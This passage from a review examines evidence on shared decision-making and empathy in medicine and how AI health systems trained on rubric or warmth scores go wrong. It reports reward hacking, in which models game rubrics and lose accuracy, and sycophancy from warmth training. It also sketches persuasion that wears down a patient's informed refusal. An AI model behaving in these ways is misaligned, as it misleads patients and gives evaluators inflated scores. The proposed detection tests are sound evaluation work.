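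Other trials of decision aids have had mixed results. An earlier trial of Statin Choice found better adherence, but patients reported their own adherence. *What information is used in treatment decision aids?* lists a trial of bone-strengthening drugs in which patients given an aid were more likely to reach 80% adherence, and a statin trial that found no difference.

*Shared Decision-Making in Cardiovascular Risk Factor Management* (Elias, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the largest collection of relevant trials, covering 57 randomised trials and 88,578 patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or other cardiovascular risk factors. Adherence improved in 3 of the 18 trials that measured it, blood fats in 2 of 14, and blood pressure in 1 of 18. Pooling results can reveal a benefit too small for any single trial to detect, but a pooled analysis of ten of the trials also showed no change in blood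 pressure.

Blood sugar did improve more with shared decision-making. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, fell by an additional 0.20 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39). The cause is less clear because some of the programmes also taught patients to adjust their own insulin or gave them weeks of telephone coaching, so sharing decisions may have contributed little. Elias and colleagues rated none of the studies as good in quality.

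*Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* cites two research syntheses on shared decision-making. One covered 16 diabetes studies and found little evidence of a link between shared decision-making and either adherence or blood sugar. The other covered 23 studies of various conditions and found moderate evidence that shared decision-making has no effect on adherence.

Choosing the wrong outcome can make these results look better or worse than they are. In *Effects of nurse-led shared decision-making support based on a decision aid*, a trial among people with small growths in their lungs, 73% of patients who received the support had at least one recommended test, compared with 49% of the others. The researchers count this as better adherence, and so treat any informed refusal of a test as a failure. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues,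 2026) found no significant link between shared decision-making and deaths across 15 trials in intensive care. Families there sometimes must decide whether to continue a treatment that the patient would not have wanted, so a good conversation won't always prolong life.

Researchers have not yet agreed on what such trials should measure. *Development of a core outcome set for the evaluation of shared decision-making* (Hoffmann, Butterworth and colleagues, September 2026) sets out a plan for drawing up a standard list of outcomes.

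### When observers notice a change and patients don't

Cochrane's *A review of activities to help healthcare professionals share decisions about care*, which covers 87 studies published up to June 2017, gives evaluators who rely on process scores the most reason to worry. When researchers trained clinicians or sent them reminders, observers' ratings of shared decision-making rose by 0.70 standard deviations, but patients' ratings rose by only 0.03. When programmes involved both clinicians and patients, observers' ratings rose by 1.10 and patients' by 0.13.

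Clinicians may have learned to say what scores well on observers' checklists without making patients feel more involved. Patients' ratings may also have been too high already to rise much. The reviewers warn that the certainty of all this evidence is low or very low, and the two sets of ratings came mostly from different studies. *A systematic review of shared decision making training programs for general practitioners* pooled 15 studies and found a more encouraging result: patients' ratings improved by 0.53 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.90.

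The Cochrane review found only one study, with 359 patients, that measured quality of life after an intervention aimed at clinicians alone. Mental wellbeing may have improved slightly, and physical wellbeing showed no clear change.

### Empathy

*Physicians' Empathy and Clinical Outcomes for Diabetic Patients* (Hojat et al., 2011), an often-cited study on empathy, covered 891 patients of 29 family physicians in Philadelphia. Among patients whose physicians scored high on empathy, 56% had good blood sugar control, compared with 40% among patients of low scorers. For LDL cholesterol control, the figures were 59% and 44%.

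Laboratory tests are a much better outcome than self-reports, but the design doesn't support a causal claim. The study didn't randomly assign patients to physicians, and with 29 physicians, a few who were both kind and unusually organised could have produced much of the difference. The physicians also rated their own empathy. The Brazilian studies found that doctors' self-ratings had little to do with their patients' experience, so the high scorers' patients may not have experienced more empathy.

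Keshtkar and colleagues found two newer studies of empathy, both of people with diabetes in Saudi Arabia. Patients who saw their physician as more empathic adhered better, with a correlation of 0.40 in the larger study. Both studies measured empathy and adherence at a single point in time, so either could have influenced the other.

Randomised trials suggest a smaller effect. *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick et al., 2018) pooled trials in which some clinicians expressed more empathy than usual. Those clinicians' patients did better by about 0.18 standard deviations, mostly on outcomes they reported themselves, such as pain and anxiety. This means the average patient of a more empathic clinician did better than about 57% of the other patients. These results support the claim that empathy improves how patients feel, but not that it prevents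 events such as strokes.

### Satisfied patients

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome for a developer to collect, since a system can ask for a star rating at the end of every conversation. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton and colleagues, 2012) gives a reason to distrust it. The study followed 51,946 adults from a national American survey and compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied. The most satisfied were less likely to visit an emergency department, but they had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay and spent about 9% more on prescription drugs. Among the 36,428 people whose survival the researchers could trace, the most satisfied had a 26% higher death rate (confidence interval 5% to 53%).

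The more satisfied patients in Fenton and colleagues' study may have died at a higher rate because doctors pleased them by ordering tests and drugs they didn't need, some of which did harm. Critics reply that seriously ill people see more of their doctors and may be more grateful to them. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic illnesses, self-reported health and earlier use of care, but two people who both call their health "fair" can have very different chances of surviving the next four years. The study also measured satisfaction only once, often years before a death. It therefore can't show that satisfying patients causes more deaths, but it does show that an evaluator can't assume satisfied patients are healthier.

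There is more direct evidence that patients reward a particular prescription. Martinez and colleagues (2018) examined 8,437 online consultations for coughs, colds and similar infections in *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction in Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*. The share of patients who gave their doctor five stars was:

- 72.5% when the doctor prescribed nothing
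- 86.0% when the doctor prescribed something other than an antibiotic
- 90.9% when the doctor prescribed an antibiotic.

Viruses cause most of these infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. The doctors did not prescribe at random, so some of the gap may reflect which patients were sicker or which doctors were friendlier. But the ratings came immediately after the consultation, before an antibiotic could have helped, so recovery can't explain them.

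### From clinicians to AI systems

To get from this research to the claim that a higher-scoring AI system makes patients healthier, one has to accept four premises:

1. Patients whose clinicians communicate well are healthier.
2. The communication causes at least part of the difference.
3. A process score captures the part of communication that has this effect.
4. The same behaviour has the same effect when it comes from an AI system.

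The evidence for the first premise is good for self-reported adherence, patchy for laboratory results and contradictory for satisfaction. Trials strongly support the second premise when the outcome is knowledge or a choice that fits the patient's values. They give it some support for pain and anxiety, and little for cholesterol or blood pressure.

The third premise is doubtful because observers and patients so often disagree about the same consultation, and an LLM judge adds its own errors. Even if every link were real, each one would weaken the connection. In a simple chain, where each step affects only the next, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the way. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.64 with trained raters' scores, as GPT-4o's did on OPTION-5, that the raters' scores correlate at 0.19 with adherence, and that adherence correlates at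 0.30 with a patient's later health. Then

correlation between judge's score and health = 0.64 × 0.19 × 0.30 = 0.04

An evaluator would need roughly 6,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. This is only an illustration, because the three numbers come from different settings and the last is a guess. But it shows why a study of a few hundred people could miss a real benefit, and why a two-point lead on a benchmark is very weak evidence of better health.

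The fourth premise is the weakest because, in the human studies, patients usually spoke to someone who could act on what they said. If the statin patient tells their doctor about a sore leg, the doctor can order a blood test, halve the dose, switch to another drug or stop the treatment. A system that gives an equally kind and clear answer may only be able to suggest calling the doctor. Research on contextual errors supports this concern, since patients improved more often when the doctor's plan addressed their circumstances. The voice agent that lowered patients' blood sugar was likewise able to change their insulin dose.

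Many patients see the same doctor for years. They may take a tablet partly because they trust the doctor, or because they will have to face the doctor again in three months. The doctor is also professionally and legally responsible for the advice. A conversation with an AI system may involve none of this. If the benefit of good communication comes from the relationship, an AI system won't reproduce it by saying the same things a doctor would.

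Chatbots could also have advantages over clinicians. They are available at two in the morning, and some people may find it easier to tell a program that they have stopped taking their tablets. Gains in patients' knowledge will probably carry over best. Decision aids improve knowledge even as printed leaflets, so a conversational system that presents the same facts accurately has a fair chance of doing so too. To test effects on adherence and health, an evaluator could run a trial in which every patient has the same kind of conversation, but for half of them a prescriber also receives their concerns and can act on them within a day. If only that half does better, the prescriber's help mattered more than the wording of the conversation.

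### What patients are owed

Many supporters of shared decision-making value it as a patient's right, whether or not it improves health. The Institute of Medicine's *Shared Decision-Making Strategies for Best Care* traces the term to the work of a 1982 American presidential commission on ethical problems in medicine. The Cochrane review of clinicians' training notes that people now accept patients' involvement as a right. On this view, the statin patient should have a say because it is their body, their daily routine and their risk of a stroke. A doctor who concealed the option of declining would wrong them even if the tablet prevented a heart attack.

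The argument also changes how to interpret the weak evidence on health outcomes. When a decision is preference-sensitive, there is no reason to expect patients who choose for themselves to have lower cholesterol. The relevant outcome is decision quality, which decision aids substantially improved in trials.

Shared decision-making takes up clinicians' limited time. Using a decision aid during a consultation added 1.5 minutes on average. For a clinician who sees 30 patients a day, that is 45 minutes that other patients might have needed. This is a serious objection to making every clinic discuss every decision at length. It is a weaker objection to an AI system that talks to patients at home, provided that patients who want a short answer can get one.

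Patients' right to share in a decision justifies scoring a system on whether it gives honest information about the options, offers patients a real chance to say what matters to them, and respects an informed refusal. That right doesn't justify scoring a warm tone or a seventh-grade reading level, which belong on a counselling rubric only if they help patients understand or feel better. A developer could fairly say that the system gives patients an informed choice if tests with patients confirm it. The developer would need a trial with health outcomes to advertise a high score for shared decision-making as a health benefit.

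## What happens when a system is trained to score well

A developer whose system scores badly on shared decision-making will probably try to raise the score. The score remains a useful guide if the system gets better at counselling, but the system may also learn to score well in ways that don't help patients.

### How a score becomes a target

Developers can train a system on people's preferences. People pick the better of two replies, the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, and the system learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. With a rubric reward, an LLM judge scores several replies to the same message, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and revise its written instructions until the score goes up, as the PatientAgentBench researchers did in their case study.

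All these methods train a system to score well on a proxy. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. The usual modern version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

If doctors who ask patients about their worries usually take the answers into account, an evaluator could score only the asking and still get a fair idea of both. But a system trained on that score does just as well if it asks and then ignores the answer, which is easier. As training continues, the score becomes a worse measure of whether the patient's answer mattered. In Basu's experiment, models similarly reported considering patients' values, but their recommendations barely changed.

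### Easy marks

Most rubric rewards add up marks. Leaving penalties aside, the formula is

reward = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of the criteria

Suppose a rubric for the statin patient has ten criteria of equal weight. Six are about the decision: the system says there is a choice, describes declining as reasonable, gives the figures per 1,000, explains how likely muscle pain is, asks what matters to the patient, and uses the answer. The other four are advice on diet, exercise, smoking and sleep. One conversation meets every criterion except asking what matters and using the answer, so it scores 0.8. Another meets all six decision criteria but includes only the advice on exercise, so it scores 0.7. Training would favour the first conversation, even though it left the patient out of the decision.

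*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar effect with real medical questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a summed rubric reward. Each of the 300 training steps used 64 questions with eight replies to each, so a judge marked about 154,000 replies in total, giving the model many chances to find shortcuts.

The researchers then scored the model on HealthBench in two ways. "Coverage" is the ordinary HealthBench score. "Appropriateness" is the score on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which they kept out of training. These criteria measure whether the reply gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

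| Version of the model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on the same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Trained on groups with added failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary training raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, including one that the reply shouldn't bury the referral in a mass of text.

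Language models graded both measures, so their errors could have affected the result. But two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's replies, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. Length alone doesn't explain the drop. Halving the length limit made replies 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1.

In the third row of the table, the researchers kept every criterion but grouped related ones, and a group earned marks only if the reply met all its criteria. If the statin patient's six decision criteria formed one group and the four lifestyle criteria another, the conversation that left the patient out would drop from 0.8 to 0.4, while the better one would get 0.6.

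Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose the system asks what matters to the patient in 10% of conversations and meets each of the other five decision criteria in 90%, independently of one another. Under a plain sum, an extra percentage point on any criterion adds the same amount to the average reward. Under grouping, the benefit depends on how often the system meets the rest of the group:

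benefit of asking more often: proportional to 0.9⁵ = 0.59

benefit of improving one of the others: proportional to 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066

Asking more often now raises the score nine times as much. In the experiment, though, grouping the criteria without changing them recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness. Marks from different groups are still added together, so extra material continued to raise the score.

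Omissions from the rubric matter too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined a collection of rubrics in which 90% of the weight rewarded replies for containing something and 9% went to correctness or to avoiding something undesirable. A rubric for the statin patient can easily include "mentions muscle pain", but nobody can list every false statement a system might make about it.

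The researchers trained another small model on medical questions and compared it with the original. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 86% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original on 78%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. This is called reward hacking, where a system raises its reward while moving away from what the reward is meant to measure.

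A weak judge makes the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that a model had newly met, according to the judge that supplied its reward. When that judge was GPT-4o mini, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these new passes early in medical training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, they rejected 15% to 21% throughout. The most common error was giving full credit when a response met only half of a criterion. For example, a criterion might require a system to explain both how likely muscle pain is and what to do about it, but the judge would give full credit for the first part alone.

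Both studies used small models and single replies, and neither followed patients. They provide good evidence that a rubric score can rise while other measures of quality fall, but they don't show how often this happens in the systems that patients use.

### Warmth and accuracy

A developer might instead train a system to sound kinder. If the statin patient then wrote, "I feel so low about all this, and I know these tablets ruin everyone's muscles", the system could respond sympathetically and agree. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users' mistaken views sycophancy.

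Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth has this effect. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions of each model the same factual questions.

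All five models made more errors after the training. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, and the largest average for any test was 8.6, on medical exam questions. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably come from the worst combinations of model and question. The statin patient's message expresses sadness and states a false belief. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

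Ordinary benchmarks could easily have missed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b did worse on general knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, terse style. Depending on the test, these models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', which suggests that warmth, not the extra training, caused the problem.

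The claims in the *Nature* article are a little more cautious than those in the same researchers' preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The preprint included cold versions of only two models, which made significantly fewer errors than the warm versions in about 90% of comparisons. After the researchers added GPT-4o, the share fell to 79%.

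In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth causes the errors. They trained three models about the size of Llama-8b on nearly 16,000 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original wording and once with warm wording. If warmth were the cause, training on the original wording should do little harm.

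| Test and model | Before training | Original wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam, Llama | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Medical exam, Qwen3 | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| Medical exam, DeepSeek | 68% | 58% | 59% |
| Medical reasoning, Llama | 43% | 42% | 41% |
| Medical reasoning, Qwen3 | 49% | 37% | 35% |
| Medical reasoning, DeepSeek | 47% | 37% | 37% |

Models trained on the warm wording never scored more than two points below those trained on the original wording, although both versions considerably lowered the scores of two models. Shi and colleagues think the drops came mainly from a mismatch between chatty training conversations and exam-style tests. When they used a smaller set of examples that resembled the tests, warm training changed medical exam scores by two points at most.

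They also tried changing only the instructions. In the "selective empathy" version, they told the model to acknowledge feelings in a sentence or two when the subject was emotional, answer factual questions directly, and correct wrong assumptions.

| Instructions | GPT-4o-mini, exam | GPT-4o-mini, reasoning | Llama, exam | Llama, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, with no emotional language | 75.6% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 43.4% |
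| Warm in every reply | 73.2% | 63.3% | 42.6% | 21.7% |
| Selective empathy | 76.2% | 61.9% | 61.8% | 46.0% |

Constant warmth halved Llama's medical reasoning score but slightly raised GPT-4o-mini's. Selective empathy kept both models accurate, but GPT-4o-mini's replies to mental health questions scored 3.35 out of 5 for empathy, below the 3.67 they scored when the model was instructed to avoid emotional language altogether. It seems to have limited warmth even where warmth was appropriate.

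None of the instructions removed sycophancy. With the most effective ones, GPT-4o-mini still chose the answer matching the user's stated opinion 89% of the time, and Llama 77% of the time. These questions were about politics, philosophy and language research, often with only two possible answers, so a model that ignored the user would also match fairly often. The rates therefore don't estimate how often a model would agree with a false belief about statins.

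Shi and colleagues trained a small model with a reward based mainly on an LLM judge's empathy scores, which is close to what a developer of a counselling system might do. The model's empathy rating on the mental health questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 35% to 29%. Its medical exam and reasoning scores hardly changed. The experiment was a single run with one model.

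The two studies support retesting accuracy after any change of tone, even one made only through instructions. They don't support the claim that a kind system has to be less accurate. Their control experiments gave conflicting results, since cold rewriting did little harm in one study and the original wording did substantial harm in the other. Differences in the amount of training data, the training settings or the models could explain this. Shi and colleagues didn't repeat the test that matters most for the statin patient, in which a user states a false belief about a factual question, so the other study's result on that test still needs an independent check.

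When Shi and colleagues added an emotional sentence to medical reasoning questions, accuracy fell from 43% to 29% even in the Llama model that had not been trained for warmth. The model sometimes pointed the user to crisis support instead of answering.

### Developing and judging with the same rubric

Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) developed an AI hearing specialist without changing the underlying model, GPT-5 (*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*). The system held consultations with a simulated patient on 73 practice cases in English and Chinese. After each attempt, a language model scored the transcript on a 21-item rubric and extracted lessons for the next attempt. The lessons that proved useful became a list of 19 written rules.

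The researchers then compared the system with 17 practising audiologists on 58 new simulated cases. Four other audiologists rated the transcripts without knowing which came from the system. The system scored higher in all 58 cases, averaging 4.30 out of 5 against the audiologists' 2.96. It led by 1.72 points on shared decision-making.

The raters used the same 21 items that had guided the system's development. Some of the system's rules correspond directly to items. For instance, the rubric gives marks for checking the patient's understanding and for responding to emotions, and the system has a rule for each. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and that hiding the source of each transcript doesn't remove the problem.

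The result still has some value because the test cases were new, the raters were human, and some of the improvements would matter under any rubric. For example, both raters found a failure to escalate appropriately in 17 of the human consultations and only one of the system's. Training a system to score well on a well-designed rubric may also improve the care it gives. But the comparison can't separate better care from a closer fit to the rubric. To do that, an evaluator could give the human audiologists the same rubric and practice cases, or have other specialists write new criteria and rescore the transcripts.

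The rules are a reason for caution. One suppresses urgent referral for a new or sudden symptom if a specialist has already assessed it, and makes no exception for a symptom that gets worse. Another limits questions about the patient's own account to two turns, which conflicts with a rule requiring a full history over several turns. Li and colleagues say clinicians would have to revise such rules before the system could be used. Clinicians can at least read the rules, which they couldn't do if training had changed the model's parameters instead.

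### Persuasion in place of choice

A system rewarded for adherence could fail the statin patient more directly. Suppose the developer counts how many patients agree to take the tablet. Mentioning muscle pain late and briefly would probably raise the count, and so would persistence. If 40 in 100 patients refuse at first, and each further attempt wins over a fifth of those still refusing, then after three more attempts

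40 × 0.8³ = 20

patients still refuse. Acceptance has risen from 60% to about 80%, although nobody has learned anything new about statins.

AI can be very persuasive on other subjects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations each. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The canvassers also raised real charity donations by 6.6 points, and AI raised them by considerably more (confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0).

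The study did not test medical advice. Donating is also very different from taking a tablet every day for ten years, and a patient who gives in during a conversation may never collect the prescription. But some of the techniques would carry over easily. People rated AI above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, including anticipated regret. An AI could use anticipated regret with the statin patient by asking how they would feel if they had a stroke next year. The question might help someone who hasn't thought about that possibility, or frighten someone out of a decision they had already considered carefully.

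A developer wouldn't need a leading company's best model to build a persuasive system. A study of nearly 77,000 people in the UK found that training can make very small, widely available models as persuasive on political issues as the largest commercial ones (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025).

Any limit on persuasion will be somewhat arbitrary because, as Zohny and colleagues point out, people find it hard to agree on how much is too much. They discuss asking patients at the start how much persuasion they would accept. A rubric could then let the system argue for the tablet if the statin patient has asked for a frank opinion, but not after an informed refusal.

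### Trust in wrong answers

Training on patients' ratings works only if patients rate wrong answers lower. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, casts doubt on whether they do. In the study, 300 people evaluated replies to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the replies, and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's replies into high and low accuracy.

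Participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's replies from the doctors'. Hedrih's (2025) summary for general readers, *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, explains that they liked the accurate AI replies best but rated the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors' replies. Training a system on such ratings would therefore do little to discourage a confident error about statins and muscle damage. This is an inference, because the study measured people's opinions of replies and didn't train a system on them.

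### Signs and tests

Evaluators can look for these failures while a system is still in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method in which two judge models score the system's replies to unfamiliar test cases every 20 training steps. One judge supplies the training reward, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. If one judge consistently gives higher scores, the gap between them stays constant. A growing gap probably means the system is learning to score well with the reward judge in particular. The method wouldn't reveal a fault in the rubric, because both judges use the same criteria.

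The other failures need tests of their own:

| Failure | Warning sign | Test with the statin patient | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy marks | Scores rise on the training rubric but not on criteria kept out of training | Delete the sentence that says declining is reasonable, and check that the score falls | Shown in small models, mostly with LLM judges |
| Warmth that agrees with errors | Empathy scores rise while the system corrects fewer mistakes | Ask about muscle damage with and without sadness, and with and without the false belief | Shown for factual questions, but the cause is disputed |
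| Fitting one rubric | A lead shrinks when other clinicians write the criteria | Rescore the same conversations with a new rubric | Same rubric used twice; effect on the result unknown |
| Wearing down a refusal | More patients accept, but fewer can name a side effect | Have an informed patient decline twice, and count further attempts to persuade them | Plausible, since AI persuades people on other subjects |
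| Convincing errors | Patients' ratings stay high when clinicians find mistakes | Add known errors to the replies that patients rate | Shown for readers' ratings; plausible as a result of training |

Before training a system, evaluators can run the deletion test, which removes the key recommendation from replies to see how much the reward falls. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the summed reward fell by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. These results would have given a developer good reason to change the reward before training.

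### The case for scoring these qualities anyway

Empathy and shared decision-making are worth keeping in the training score alongside accuracy, because patients benefit from a clear explanation and a say in the decision whether or not these improve their health. Benchmarks that ignored them would favour accurate systems that people can't use. In the Oxford experiment, people using language models did much worse than the models did alone. Accuracy on exam questions is also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it too.

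Leaving a model untrained isn't clearly better for patients either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the original model did well on appropriateness partly because its cautious answers left out most of what the longer rubrics asked for.

The same study gives some evidence that a system can improve in both respects. When the researchers trained the small model to imitate example answers released with the rubrics, instead of rewarding it for rubric marks, appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3 and its ordinary HealthBench score rose from 26 to 35. But its score on medical exam questions fell by almost six points.

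A developer can therefore keep scoring a system on empathy and shared decision-making, as long as some of the criteria never influence training. Clinicians and patients who had no part in building the system could write those criteria and use them to decide whether it is ready for release. If the developer revises the system in response to the results, the next release needs a new set of these criteria.
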